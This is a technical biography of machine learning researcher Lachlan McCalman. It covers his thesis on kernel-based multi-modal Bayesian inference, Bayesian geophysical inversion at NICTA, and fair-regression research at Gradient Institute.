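# Lachlan McCalman: machine learning research from NICTA and Data61 to Gradient Institute

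## Education and doctoral research on Bayesian inference for robots

Lachlan McCalman is an Australian machine learning researcher and engineer. He worked at the public research centre NICTA and its successor, Data61, before co-founding Gradient Institute, a Sydney non-profit that works on safe and responsible AI. He began by researching how a robot should reason when its evidence supports two incompatible answers.

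McCalman took honours in theoretical physics at the Australian National University and a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Sydney, according to his author profile on The Conversation, which dates from his Data61 years. Fabio Ramos supervised his doctorate at the university's Australian Centre for Field Robotics. In his thesis, *Function Embeddings for Multi-modal Bayesian Inference*, McCalman also thanks the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte for pushing him towards harder problems and for many chances to present to researchers from around the world, but does not call Durrant-Whyte a supervisor. The thesis is dated October and cites a conference paper McCalman published in 2013, so it dates from October 2013 at the earliest. He was already working at NICTA when he finished.

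Two robotics papers came before the thesis work. A bibliographic database entry, *Lachlan McCalman*, has him on "Bayesian filtering with wavefunctions" in 2010, which he wrote with Durrant-Whyte, and on a 2011 paper about how mixed teams of mobile robots can work out their positions without central control. Filtering here means keeping a running estimate of something that moves, such as a robot's position, and correcting it as measurements arrive. The wavefunction idea did not last. In 2013 McCalman, O'Callaghan and Ramos, in *Multi-Modal Estimation with Kernel Embeddings for Learning Motion Models*, placed it in a family of methods whose filtering equations are "generally insoluble", and built on a different representation. (Simon O'Callaghan, like Alistair Reid and Dan Steinberg from the same doctoral years, was later a colleague.)

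### Bayes' rule and multi-modal distributions

Bayes' rule turns the belief someone holds before seeing the data, the prior, into the belief they should hold afterwards, the posterior. For a hypothesis X and an observation y:

P(X | y) = P(y | X) P(X) / P(y)

P(X) is the prior. P(y | X) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if X is true. P(y) is the probability of the observation summed over every hypothesis, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

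McCalman illustrates the rule with characters from the Terminator films. A robot is searching the United States for one man, John Connor. Its face detector fires with probability 0.99 on his face and 0.01 on anybody else's, and it has just fired in a busy New York street. The robot has no idea where Connor is, so its prior is one over the US population, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. The posterior is then

(0.99 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.99 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × (1 − 3.7 × 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷

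or roughly one chance in 2.7 million. A detector that is right 99% of the time is still almost certainly wrong here, because a 1% false alarm rate across some 270 million people yields 2.7 million false matches for the single true one.

The denominator is easy to calculate when there are only two hypotheses. For a continuous quantity such as a position, it is an integral over every possible value, which has an exact solution for only a few families of distribution. Roboticists have usually avoided this problem by assuming that every distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The Kalman filter, the standard tracking method, assumes this along with linear motion. A Gaussian process, which learns an unknown function from data, is far more flexible about the function's shape, but it too gives each prediction a bell-shaped uncertainty with only one peak.

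A distribution with one peak works poorly when a robot drives around an obstacle unobserved, because the robot may have gone left or right. An accurate prediction is multi-modal, with a peak on each side of the obstacle and very little probability between them. A Gaussian has to cover both routes with a single peak, which lies between them and puts the robot's most likely position inside the obstacle. A planner relying on this estimate would use a position the robot could not occupy.

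### From samples to a posterior

McCalman's starting point was kernel Bayes' rule, an algorithm that Kenji Fukumizu, Le Song and Arthur Gretton published in 2011. (He later visited Fukumizu's laboratory in Tokyo.) It needs no formula for the prior or the likelihood and learns both from examples. The basic ingredient is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. McCalman mostly used the Gaussian kernel

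k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 when x and x′ coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate the width σ controls.

To represent a distribution, place a kernel on each of N samples x₁, …, x_N drawn from it and take the average:

m(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, t)

The result is a smooth function of t that is high where samples are dense. For the Gaussian kernel, different distributions always have different exact averages, so in principle the exact average determines the distribution completely. The error from using only N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

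The Bayesian update then works on the weights of the kernels. The training data are N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each a state of the world and the observation that went with it. The prior comes as samples uⱼ with weights γⱼ. Given a new observation y, the algorithm computes

β = (K + NεI)⁻¹ M γ

α = ΛL ((ΛL)² + δI)⁻¹ Λ ℓ(y)

K is the table of kernel scores between training states, Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). M contains the scores between training states and prior samples, Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, uⱼ), and L contains the scores between training observations. Λ is a matrix with β on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ℓ(y) is the list of scores between each training observation and the new one, and I is the identity matrix. The small positive constants ε and δ keep the matrix inversions stable. The sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, t) represents the posterior.

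Roughly, β reweights the training states to resemble the prior, and α then gives more weight to those whose observations resembled y. Linear algebra on N-by-N matrices replaces the difficult integral. For tracking, a prediction step uses successive states in the training data to move the weights from one update forward in time, and the result serves as the prior for the next update.

The algorithm's output is not yet a probability distribution, because some of the αᵢ can be negative and the function they define can dip below zero. Earlier users of the algorithm could extract a single best guess or an average from it, but not the full shape of the uncertainty. Capturing that shape was the reason for dropping the Gaussian assumption. In the thesis, Connor escapes because the Terminator robot gets this far in working out its aim but cannot interpret the result.

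McCalman's main contribution was a way back. He takes a mixture of Gaussians, p(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(t), in which each pᵢ is a bell with a fixed centre and width (the centres are usually the training points), and looks for the weights w that bring the mixture's own kernel representation as close as possible to the posterior's. That amounts to minimising

½ wᵀ(A + λI)w − wᵀBα, subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

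Aᵢⱼ is the inner product, a measure of overlap, between the representations of bells i and j. Bᵢⱼ is the overlap between bell i and the kernel at training point j, and λ penalises extreme weights. The constraints ensure that the result is a probability distribution. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so the surface to minimise is bowl-shaped and a standard solver cannot settle in a false minimum. A and B do not depend on the observations, so the software computes them only once. A tracker needs to solve for w only when somebody wants to see the distribution.

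McCalman and colleagues chose the kernel widths and the values of ε, δ and λ by maximising the probability that the recovered posterior assigned to held-out data. Minimising squared error is more common, but with two peaks it favours their average, which would again put the estimate inside the obstacle.

### The 2013 experiments

McCalman and colleagues tested the method on three motion problems, each with 600 training points.

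The simulation follows a body around two loops that meet. Every ten time steps it picks one of the loops at random, and every five the tracker gets a noisy reading of the body's position. Between the choice and the next reading, the true posterior distribution has two peaks. The team knew this distribution because the motion was simulated, so they could score each method by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from it, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The main rival was a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses called particles, moves each according to a model of the motion, and favours those that fit the readings. One version was given the exact equations of motion and the outcome of each random choice. Even so, according to the caption on the results, it needed 1,000 particles in two dimensions and 10,000 in three to do better than McCalman's method. According to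 the accompanying text, it did better only with 10,000. A particle filter without the random choices did worse than McCalman's method in both settings. So did the GP-BayesFilter, a particle filter that learns its models with Gaussian processes. It is the fairer comparison because it also had only the 600 examples to learn from.

The second test used a real slot car on an 11-metre track with loops and banked curves. The task was to infer the car's speed along the track from a small onboard sensor, which recorded orientation and acceleration as six numbers at a time. An overhead camera provided the true speed. The training data covered about five laps, and the test used another 400 points. The score was the mean log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability density a method assigned to the true speed. Higher scores are better.

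| Test | McCalman's method | Rival | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot car speed | −1.332 | GP-BayesFilter, 1,000 particles | −5.083 |
| Pedestrian direction | 2.903 | Gaussian process | 2.052 |

With natural logarithms, the slot car gap means that McCalman's method put about 43 times as much probability density on the true speed at a typical step as the particle filter did. Part of that gap probably comes from how the particle filter's output was smoothed. A particle filter outputs points, which have to be smoothed into a curve before scoring, and the usual rule of thumb made the curve too narrow and so overconfident. When McCalman reran the test for his thesis, he also tried the smoothing width that worked best for the particle filter in hindsight. This improved its score, but his method still scored better.

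The pedestrian test posed the same problem as the obstacle example, but in a real office. A laser scanner had tracked people walking to a common destination, and the aim was to learn which way people tend to head at each spot on the floor, so that a robot could follow them. People walked through one corridor in both directions. The Gaussian process averaged left and right and predicted straight down, into the wall, while McCalman's method kept both directions. The numerical gap was smaller than for the slot car (a factor of about 2.3 in density, over 4,000 test points), but the consequence was easier to see. The team ran simulated robots on the two maps, moving them 0.2 metres at a time and using their current heading to choose between peaks. Those on the new map reached the goal, while some of those on the Gaussian process map drove into the kitchen bench.

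All three problems suit the method, and McCalman and colleagues picked them to show what multi-modal estimates can do. The thesis reruns help check how robust the results are, and they show that performance clearly depended a good deal on tuning. McCalman extended the simulation to as many as ten dimensions, and the quadratic program version performed best throughout. The worst variant he tried first rescaled every coordinate to the same spread, as the 2013 paper had done. It then obtained the final distribution by setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest, which takes less computation than the quadratic program. He blamed the coordinate rescaling, which stretched the thin direction of the rings until a single kernel width could no longer suit all of them. On the slot car, zeroing the negative weights beat the quadratic program, and he could not say whether this was a real difference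 or the result of too little tuning.

### Limits, large datasets and quantiles

McCalman and colleagues limited the training set to 600 points to keep running times short on a desktop PC. Computation grows with the cube of the number of points, so doubling the data takes eight times as much computation, though approximating the matrices can reduce this growth to the square. Tuning requires even more computation. The theoretical guarantee for kernel Bayes' rule is also weak, ensuring only that the error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−4/27), where N is the number of training points. At that rate, halving the guaranteed error would require about 108 times as much data, although McCalman notes that convergence is faster in practice.

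The method also performs poorly far from its training data, as does any method that learns its shape from examples. With a Gaussian process, the choice of kernel at least determines the behaviour there, but McCalman wrote that the behaviour of kernel Bayes' rule was not well understood.

A plain implementation could not go much beyond 10,000 points on the hardware of the time, so McCalman developed a sparse version in his thesis. It replaces the n training points with a much smaller set of m invented ones, called "pseudo-inputs", and adjusts their positions until the resulting posterior gives the real data the highest probability. The matrix computation for a prediction grows with m³ instead of n³, though training still has to pass over all the data. The sparse version beat several Gaussian process methods designed for large datasets at estimating the age of abalone from their size and weight.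 On Kin-40k, a simulated robot arm with little noise, it did worse than most of them, especially as the reduced sets grew. McCalman's plausible explanation is that a method without the Gaussian assumption loses useful information when that assumption is nearly true. Training was also slow, because he had no analytic derivatives to guide the search for good pseudo-inputs.

The remaining part of the thesis is about risk. A planner often needs a bound, such as the width an obstacle will not exceed with 95% confidence, more than it needs a whole distribution. Such a bound is a quantile, the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The quickest of McCalman's estimators adds up the posterior weights of the training points below a candidate value and moves the candidate until the sum reaches the desired share. The more careful ones recover the Gaussian mixture first and then integrate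 it. The choice of estimator interacts with how the user tunes the method. Tuning separately for each quantile is slightly more accurate but can put the 90% bound below the 80% bound at some points, which is impossible for true quantiles. Tuning the whole distribution once prevents this.

On four standard datasets, the mixture-based estimators performed about as well as the best existing methods, so McCalman's description of them as "competitive" seems right. On a weather dataset, one of them scored 0.055 at the 10% quantile against 0.057 for a Gaussian process method (lower is better), but it did worse at the median, scoring 0.112 against 0.097. On recordings from a motorcycle crash test, where the noise level changes sharply over time, a Gaussian process built to model changing noise beat all of McCalman's estimators at the three quantiles he tested.

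Hsu's later work at Sydney, *Bayesian Perspectives on Conditional Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2019), uses the same mathematics and presents "deconditional" embeddings as another way to apply Bayes' rule to distributions learned from samples. McCalman listed geophysical inversion, a problem outside robotics, as a promising application. Geophysical inversion uses measurements at the surface, such as gravity, to infer the rocks that could have produced them. Many different arrangements of rock fit the same readings, so the posterior can have many peaks.

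## Geological inference at NICTA and applied work at Data61

When McCalman's thesis listed geophysical inversion as a promising application, he and his colleagues at NICTA (National ICT Australia) were already working on it. From 2012 to 2014 the Australian Renewable Energy Agency supported a project there to help geothermal companies decide where to drill.

In South Australia's Cooper Basin, granites that produce heat through radioactive decay lie under three to five kilometres of other rock, which traps the heat. Drilling that deep is expensive and therefore rare, so explorers rely on surface measurements, which are weak evidence. Haan, Ramos and Müller (2020) explain in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation and Joint Inversion for Active Sensor Fusion* that a body of unusual density near the surface can produce the same gravity reading as a much larger one further down. An inversion that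 reports only the best-fitting arrangement of rock leaves out others that fit almost as well, and a company about to drill needs to know how likely those are.

### From an exact solution to sampling

The group's first approach, in 2013, used Gaussian processes. *Bayesian Joint Inversions for the Exploration of Earth Resources* applied the method to gravity and drill-hole data from South Australia and to simulations that added magnetic readings. Alistair Reid was the first of six authors and McCalman the fourth.

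The method works because gravity is linear. Divide the ground into blocks and write φ for the list of their densities, measured as differences from the average. Each gravity reading is then a weighted sum of those densities plus noise:

y = Gφ + noise

The matrix G holds the pull of each block on each sensor. If the prior for φ is Gaussian with covariance K, and the noise has variance σ², the posterior is Gaussian too, and its mean is

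K Gᵀ (G K Gᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

A similar formula gives the uncertainty, so the software needs no sampling.

The formula fails once a sensor's response stops being a weighted sum. Seismic surveys and magnetotellurics, which uses natural electromagnetic signals to map how well the rock conducts electricity, both need numerical simulation. They are also among the most informative data available. The 2013 method further assumed that rock properties vary continuously, which suits a sharp edge between granite and sediment badly, and its computation was hard to divide among machines. And a Gaussian posterior has one peak, the very restriction McCalman's thesis set out to remove. (The exact approach kept its uses. Haan and colleagues, Ramos among them, later built on it to choose drilling sites from gravity and magnetic data.)

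McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues switched to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) in *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions* (2014). MCMC draws many samples from a posterior that cannot be calculated exactly. They did not use kernel Bayes' rule because physics already supplied the relation that the rule would have had to learn from examples. The paper has nine authors and marks McCalman, O'Callaghan and Reid as equal contributors.

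### A layered model of the ground

The 2014 software, first called Geothermal Data Fusion and later released as Obsidian, tests complete candidate "worlds". Each is a list of numbers, θ, that specifies the shape of each rock layer and the properties of its rock.

Control points on a grid set the depth of each layer's boundary. According to a later study of the software, *Efficiency and robustness in Monte Carlo sampling for 3-D geophysical inversions* (Scalzo, Kohn and colleagues, 2019), a Gaussian process fills in the surface between these points, and younger layers cut off older ones where they would overlap. In one example world, the boundaries of three sedimentary layers take nine numbers each, while the granite takes 64 because its shape is more complicated.

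The joint prior on rock properties describes how density, magnetic susceptibility, electrical resistivity and other properties vary together within each type of rock. If dense samples of a rock also tend to be resistive, a gravity reading provides some information about resistivity. Published measurements usually covered only one or two properties, so the project commissioned new laboratory tests on drill cores from the Cooper Basin. The model uses average properties for large bodies of rock and cannot resolve individual fractures.

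For each sensor, a physical simulation calculates the readings a candidate world would produce. Newton's law gives the gravity, and a heat equation gives the temperatures. The likelihood then compares simulated with actual readings. It treats the difference as Gaussian noise, but the noise level is unknown, and it covers faults in the simulation as well as in the instrument. Instead of fixing the level, the team gave it a prior of its own (an inverse-gamma distribution with shape a and scale b) and averaged over every possible value. The integral has an exact solution. For a single reading y and simulated value f(θ), it is

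P(y | θ) ∝ [1 + (y − f(θ))² / 2b]^−(a + ½)

This is a Student's t distribution. Its tails fall more slowly than a Gaussian's, so one badly fitting reading does not rule out an otherwise good world. The sampler also has one fewer unknown to estimate per sensor.

### Parallel tempering

The basic sampler, Metropolis–Hastings, starts from some world θ and proposes a small random change to θ′. It accepts the change with probability

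min(1, P(D | θ′) P(θ′) / P(D | θ) P(θ))

where D is all the data. Otherwise it stays put and counts θ again. The troublesome denominator in Bayes' rule appears in both posteriors and cancels. Over a long run, the chain visits each world in proportion to its posterior probability.

The run can be impractically long when the posterior has several peaks. Small steps seldom carry a chain across the improbable worlds between two peaks, and large steps mostly land somewhere improbable and fail. Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each at its own "temperature". In Scalzo and colleagues' version, a chain samples

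P(D | θ)^τ P(θ)

At τ = 1 this is the true posterior. At τ = 0 the data have no influence and the chain wanders freely over the prior. In between, the peaks are lower and easier to leave. From time to time neighbouring chains offer to swap worlds. If the cooler chain (τ₁) holds θ₁ and the hotter one (τ₂) holds θ₂, the swap goes ahead with probability

min(1, [P(D | θ₂) / P(D | θ₁)]^(τ₁ − τ₂))

A swap is therefore certain whenever the hotter chain's geological model fits the data better than the colder chain's. Swaps carry new peaks found by the hot chains down to the chain at τ = 1, whose samples form the answer.

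The chains need to communicate only when they swap, so they can run on separate computers. A central server chooses which worlds to test, and worker machines run the simulations, which account for most of the computation.

### The three 2014 experiments

McCalman and colleagues first tried to find granite in an artificial Cooper Basin described by 25 parameters. They ran four chains for 2,000,000 iterations, discarded the first 500,000 and kept every tenth sample from the rest, leaving 150,000. From these they calculated the probability of granite at each location and compared it with where the granite actually was. The area under the curve was 0.946, which means a randomly chosen location with granite had a 94.6% chance of receiving a higher probability than a randomly chosen location without it.

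That is a good score, but the test was easy because the team had drawn the "true" geology from the model's own prior. The test therefore couldn't show how well the model would work on real rock that didn't fit its assumptions. The area under the curve also measures only ranking. It doesn't measure whether places given a 70% chance of granite contain it about 70% of the time, which a company needs to know when weighing the cost of a hole.

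The second experiment shows how a single best guess can mislead. It simulated a basin with its basement at 10 km and a conductive, fluid-filled layer at 2.5 km. Such a layer absorbs the high-frequency part of a magnetotelluric signal, which removes most of the detail about what lies below. The standard industry approach, which adjusts the model until its predictions match the data, put the basement at 3.77 km. Its predictions still matched the measurements closely, so a user could not have detected the error from the fit.

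On the same magnetotelluric data, the Bayesian method correctly returned a very broad distribution over the depth. Adding a single gravity observation narrowed it. Gravity data also constrain depth poorly, but for a different reason, so the combination did better than either alone. The narrower result cannot be fairly compared with the 3.77 km estimate, which used no gravity data.

The third experiment measured speed. According to the paper's introduction, the algorithm can use hundreds of processors with a nearly proportional gain. The test used four desktop machines, which together ran about three times as fast as a single processor. That is about what the hardware allowed, since the single-processor run used the fastest of the four machines. Using two threads on each machine roughly doubled the speed again.

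The test was still small, and it stopped after 1,000 simulations, too few for the sampler to converge. The single processor ran one chain of 1,000 steps, while the cluster ran 25 chains of 40 steps each. The short chains are less useful for the same number of simulations, because every chain has to spend its early steps finding the probable region. McCalman and colleagues left tests on larger clusters to future work.

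### Moomba

The software's main real-world application was at the Moomba gas field in the Cooper Basin. *A Bayesian Inference Tool for Geophysical Joint Inversions* (Beardsmore, Durrant-Whyte and colleagues, 2016) combined gravity, magnetic, magnetotelluric and borehole temperature data to map, in three dimensions, the probability of granite hotter than 270°C. McCalman is one of five authors listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what. The model covered an area 35 km square to a depth of 12 km, with six layers and 101 parameters, and ran on 160 rented Amazon processor cores. This shows that the software worked at roughly the promised scale, but not how much speed each extra core added.

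Beardsmore and colleagues found that the map correlated well with an earlier one from the government agency Geoscience Australia, made by a conventional inversion. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a drilling test would provide, because both inversions relied on interpreted seismic surveys for the depth of the layers and could share an error.

Scalzo and colleagues, mostly from the University of Sydney, reran the Moomba problem in 2019 with a modified Obsidian and without the temperature data. They first compared three rules for proposing the next world. Successive samples in a chain resemble one another, so a useful measure of a rule is how many steps it takes to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

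| Rule for proposing a step | Steps per independent sample (slowest parameter) | Processor hours per independent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random steps in every direction (the original rule) | 67,800 | 10.8 |
| Steps shaped by the chain's own history | more than 143,200 | more than 19.7 |
| Preconditioned Crank–Nicolson | 28,400 | 5.5 |

The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson rule mixes the current geological model with a random draw from the prior, so its steps respect the prior's correlations between neighbouring control points. The posterior distribution for one layer's density had two peaks. Chains using the original rule crossed between them, but the balance between the peaks had not settled by the end of the run. Chains that adapted to their own history never crossed to the peak at higher density. Parallel tempering was therefore not enough by itself to sample both peaks reliably. The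 original software was workable but slow, needing about a million samples for reasonable statistics.

The results also depended on the priors, which matters more to anyone using the map. When Scalzo and colleagues loosened the assumptions about sensor noise, the typical gravity misfit rose from 0.5 to 0.8 milligals and the magnetic misfit fell from 18.8 to 5.7 nanotesla. A bridge of granite then appeared between the main body and the eastern edge of the map. They could not tell which version was more accurate without knowing more about the noise in the gravity data.

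They then removed prior knowledge one kind at a time. Without the laboratory measurements of rock properties, the software still recovered the granite's general shape. Without the seismic information about layer depths, it could not reliably infer anything about granite at 3.5 km. Average uncertainty about whether granite was present rose from 0.47 bits to 0.90, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Gravity and magnetic readings constrain depth so poorly that the result depended on the seismic interpretation included in the prior, though the Bayesian approach at least made it possible to test that dependence.

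Obsidian was designed for sedimentary basins and cannot represent the folds and faults common in mining regions. It also assumes flat ground and Gaussian rock properties, according to its documentation, NICTA's *Obsidian*. NICTA released the code under the GNU Affero General Public License, an open-source licence, and the documentation lists McCalman as the contact.

### McCalman's part in two large projects

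According to a biography published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, McCalman led both the $6.6 million geothermal project and a $12 million project called Big Data Knowledge Discovery.

The public documents on the geothermal project fit that description. He was one of three equal lead contributors to the main methods paper and the contact for the software. But the project was a broad collaboration involving four universities, three geothermal companies and the state geological agencies of South Australia and Victoria. The claim that its outcomes "met or exceeded most objectives" is the project's own assessment, from a report extracted on the web page of its funder, ARENA.

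His part in the Big Data project is less well documented. NICTA (2013) announced it that June as a three-year effort, with $4 million from the Science and Industry Endowment Fund (SIEF) and $8 million from the collaborators. Machine learning researchers worked with ecologists and laser physicists at Macquarie University and geoscientists at the University of Sydney, and the financial data company SIRCA provided computing. SIEF's *Big Data Project*, a page written during the work, lists Stephen Hardy, a technology director at NICTA, as the contact. SIEF's closing summary, *Big Data Knowledge Discovery Project* (2019), names no individuals. The biography is therefore the evidence that McCalman led the project, and none of these documents connects him with a particular tool or result.

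Like his earlier work, the project's tools focused on predictions that come with a measure of confidence. One was for "active sampling", which means taking the next measurement where the prediction is least certain. The laser physicists connected it to their apparatus so that it ran experiments automatically. McCalman and colleagues had proposed the same idea for choosing drill sites. Other results included a faster simulation of how forests evolve under different bushfire regimes and a seafloor map based on about 15,000 sediment samples. The map showed a patchwork where older maps had broad continuous belts.

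### Data61 and public writing

By 2016 NICTA had become part of Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. McCalman's profile on The Conversation lists him as a Senior Research Engineer at Data61 and describes a team that wrote and deployed machine learning software for government and industry. He also became group leader of Inference Systems Engineering. He holds that title in the Data61 interview *D61+ Live*, where he described the team's growing focus on ethics.

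The privacy association's biography lists the group's specialities as targeted auditing, spatial prediction and causal inference. Targeted auditing uses predictions to choose which cases to audit. Spatial prediction estimates a quantity at places nobody has measured, as the geological work did, and causal inference estimates what would change if somebody intervened. His profile adds that the team maintained several open-source machine learning libraries but does not name them. Neither account names a client or reports how well a system performed, so this period is much harder to assess than the geothermal one, which has public papers and code.

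His best-documented work from these years is an article for a general audience, *Ethics by numbers: how to build machine learning that cares* (McCalman, 2018). The 2018 date is that of Data61's reprint. The article first ran on The Conversation and was out by 20 October 2017, when a reader commented on CSIRO's copy. The World Economic Forum listed it as *How can we build machines that feel empathy?*, although the article likens machine learning algorithms to pocket calculators.

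McCalman argues that a machine learning system optimises only the mathematical objective its designers give it, so any ethical requirement has to be part of that objective. His example is a university that admits the students it predicts will get the best marks. A system optimised for average accuracy might be 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for women. (The figures are invented, and both can hold only if women are at most a fifth of the students, which illustrates his point that minorities count for little in an average.) The predictions might also be uncertain for some applicants, who perhaps deserve the benefit of the doubt, and the system will reproduce any prejudice in the marks it learned from. He suggests appointing an "ethics engineer" to find out what the designers consider ethical, turn that into an objective and monitor the system in use.

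He acknowledges that the aims conflict and that balancing them is a matter of judgement. But he goes too far in writing that greater accuracy for one minority group "will reduce its accuracy for another", since better data or a better model can sometimes improve both. Correcting for prejudiced marks is also harder than he makes it sound, because changing the objective to compensate requires an estimate of how far the marks were wrong, which can't be obtained from the marks themselves.

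## Co-founding Gradient Institute and research on fair regression

After years of applying machine learning for governments and companies, McCalman left Data61 to help found Gradient Institute, which would study whether such systems treat people fairly. According to the privacy association's biography, he and his team came to understand the ethical problems of using AI on a large scale, and their urgency, through their work at Data61. McCalman had written in his article on ethical algorithms that several Data61 projects had "ethical implications", but he did not name them. Neither account identifies a particular case that changed his thinking.

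### The founding

The insurer IAG, Data61 and the University of Sydney announced Gradient Institute on 13 December 2018, with IAG as lead partner. CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the institute as an independent non-profit that would research the ethics of AI and build ethical systems, aiming for a "world where all systems behave ethically". The institute also planned to train people, advocate for policy and release open-source tools for businesses and governments to adapt.

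MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University, gives 2018 as the founding year in *Gradient Institute*, while the institute dates its own "inception" to 2019 in *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*. The most likely explanation is that the partners announced it in December 2018 and most of the work began in the new year. Dan Steinberg, one of its first researchers, left Data61 for the institute in 2019. But the institute dates one of its blog posts, by Alistair Reid and Simon O'Callaghan, to 2018, so some work had started by then.

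According to MINT Lab, the three partners funded the institute jointly. The announcement gives no amounts. IAG had a practical interest in the research because it hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools, and the institute later studied insurance pricing, among other problems. Gradient Institute's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape* now lists IAG and the university as foundation members, but not Data61.

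Bill Simpson-Young became chief executive. He began his career working on C4.5, one of the first machine learning programs in commercial use, and later led research and development for Canon and Unisys. According to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*, he also served on NICTA's executive team and, as Data61's Director of Engineering and Design, led a team of 100 whose work included ethically aware machine learning.

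Tiberio Caetano became chief scientist and led the institute's research. He had spent ten years in NICTA's machine learning group and in 2012 co-founded a spin-off, Ambiata, according to MINT Lab's *Tiberio Caetano*. He led the design of Ambiata's algorithms for automated decisions in insurance, banking and other industries, according to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*. He came to the institute from Ambiata, which IAG, the institute's lead partner, had bought in 2014.

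The announcement names only these two leaders, but Gradient Institute lists McCalman as "Co-founder and former CTO" (chief technology officer). Three of his earlier colleagues also joined. Steinberg's CSIRO profile lists him at NICTA from 2013, Data61 from 2016 and the institute from 2019 to 2023. Reid and O'Callaghan had shared lead authorship of the 2014 geophysics paper with McCalman. The institute's profiles *Alistair Reid* and *Simon O'Callaghan* mention geophysics but not Data61, so it is unclear whether the two men came directly from Data61.

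### Three definitions of a fair prediction

The four former geophysics and robotics researchers soon published together again. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020), by Daniel Steinberg, Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Finnian Lattimore, Lachlan McCalman and Tiberio Caetano, proposed a way to train fairer models when the output is a number. The six authors do not say who did what, so McCalman's share is unknown.

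Regression means predicting a quantity, such as the cost of a customer's insurance claims. Most research on fairness had dealt with classification, which means choosing a category, such as approving or refusing a loan. Fairness in classification is relatively easy to check because a researcher can compare the shares of men and women approved. In regression, almost everyone may receive a different prediction, so there are no such shares to compare. A researcher who compared only group averages would miss cases where one group's predictions are right on average but much more scattered than another's.

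Steinberg and colleagues used three established criteria. Write S for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which decisions may unfairly depend. For an insurer predicting claims, the criteria are:

| Criterion | Requirement | Measure of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Predictions have the same distribution in each group | I[S; A] |
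| Separation | Among customers with the same actual claims, predictions have the same distribution in each group | I[S; A ∣ Y] |
| Sufficiency | Among customers with the same prediction, actual claims have the same distribution in each group | I[Y; A ∣ S] |

Independence rules out different predictions for men and women as groups, even if one sex costs more to insure. Separation and sufficiency allow predictions to reflect real differences in cost.

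### Measuring unfairness with mutual information

The I in the table is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no decision, the independence measure is

I[S; A] = Σ P(s, a) log₂ [P(s, a) / (P(s) P(a))]

with the sum running over every combination of decision s and group a. For a numerical prediction, an integral replaces the sum over s.

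Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants and approves 80% of one and 20% of the other. Half of all applicants get a loan. If decisions had nothing to do with group, each of the four combinations of group and decision would contain a quarter of the applicants. In fact, approved members of the favoured group make up 0.4 of the total, as do refused members of the other group, and the two remaining combinations make up 0.1 each. The mutual information is

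2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

With equal approval rates, every ratio inside the logarithms is 1 and the total is zero.

Mutual information shrinks faster than the gap in approval rates. Approval rates of 60% and 40% are a third as far apart, but the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits, a tenth as much. A value close to zero can therefore correspond to a difference that applicants would notice.

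The separation measure compares people who had the same outcome, then averages over outcomes. The sufficiency measure does the same for people who received the same prediction. Steinberg and colleagues also divide each measure by the uncertainty about a person's group that remains before the comparison, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For independence, a score of 1 means that anyone who saw the predictions could work out every person's group.

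### The penalty and the fast approximation

Training a model means searching for the parameters θ that minimise some objective. Steinberg and colleagues added a fairness term to the usual one:

θ* = argmin [ℓ_fit(y, s) + λ ℓ_θ(θ) + γ ℓ_fair(y, s, a)]

Here ℓ_fit is the prediction error, ℓ_θ penalizes extreme parameters, and ℓ_fair penalizes violations of the fairness criterion the user has chosen. The user also sets γ, the weight on ℓ_fair. When γ is zero, the fairness penalty has no effect. Raising γ reduces the violation but makes the model less accurate. McCalman had argued for this kind of design in his article.

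Kamishima and colleagues had already used a penalty based on mutual information in 2012 for yes-or-no decisions, and Fukuchi and colleagues had extended the approach to regression in 2015, but only for the independence criterion. Steinberg and colleagues covered all three criteria and made the calculation fast enough to repeat throughout training.

The formula for mutual information contains probability densities that nobody knows and that take a long time to estimate. The team avoided them by turning the problem round. They trained a second model, a classifier, to guess each person's group from the prediction. If ρ(a | s) is the probability the classifier gives to group a after seeing prediction s, and p(a) is that group's share of the data, then

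I[S; A] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / p(aᵢ)]

where n is the number of people. The sum is close to zero when the predictions are no help in guessing the group. To measure separation, the team compared a classifier that sees both the prediction and the true outcome with one that sees only the outcome. If adding the prediction makes the group easier to guess, the prediction depends on the group in a way that the outcome does not explain. Sufficiency uses the same comparison, except that the more limited classifier sees only the prediction.

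During training the predictions change at every step, so the software has to retrain the classifier each time. Logistic regression, the standard choice, would need its own iterative search at every one of those steps. The team instead used a least-squares classifier, whose best weights come from a single formula:

Ψ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ Φᵀ T

Φ contains the classifier's inputs, T records each person's group in zeros and ones, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. A linear version of the classifier uses the inputs as they are, and a quadratic version adds their squares and products. In both versions, the matrix to invert has only a few rows, regardless of how many people are in the data.

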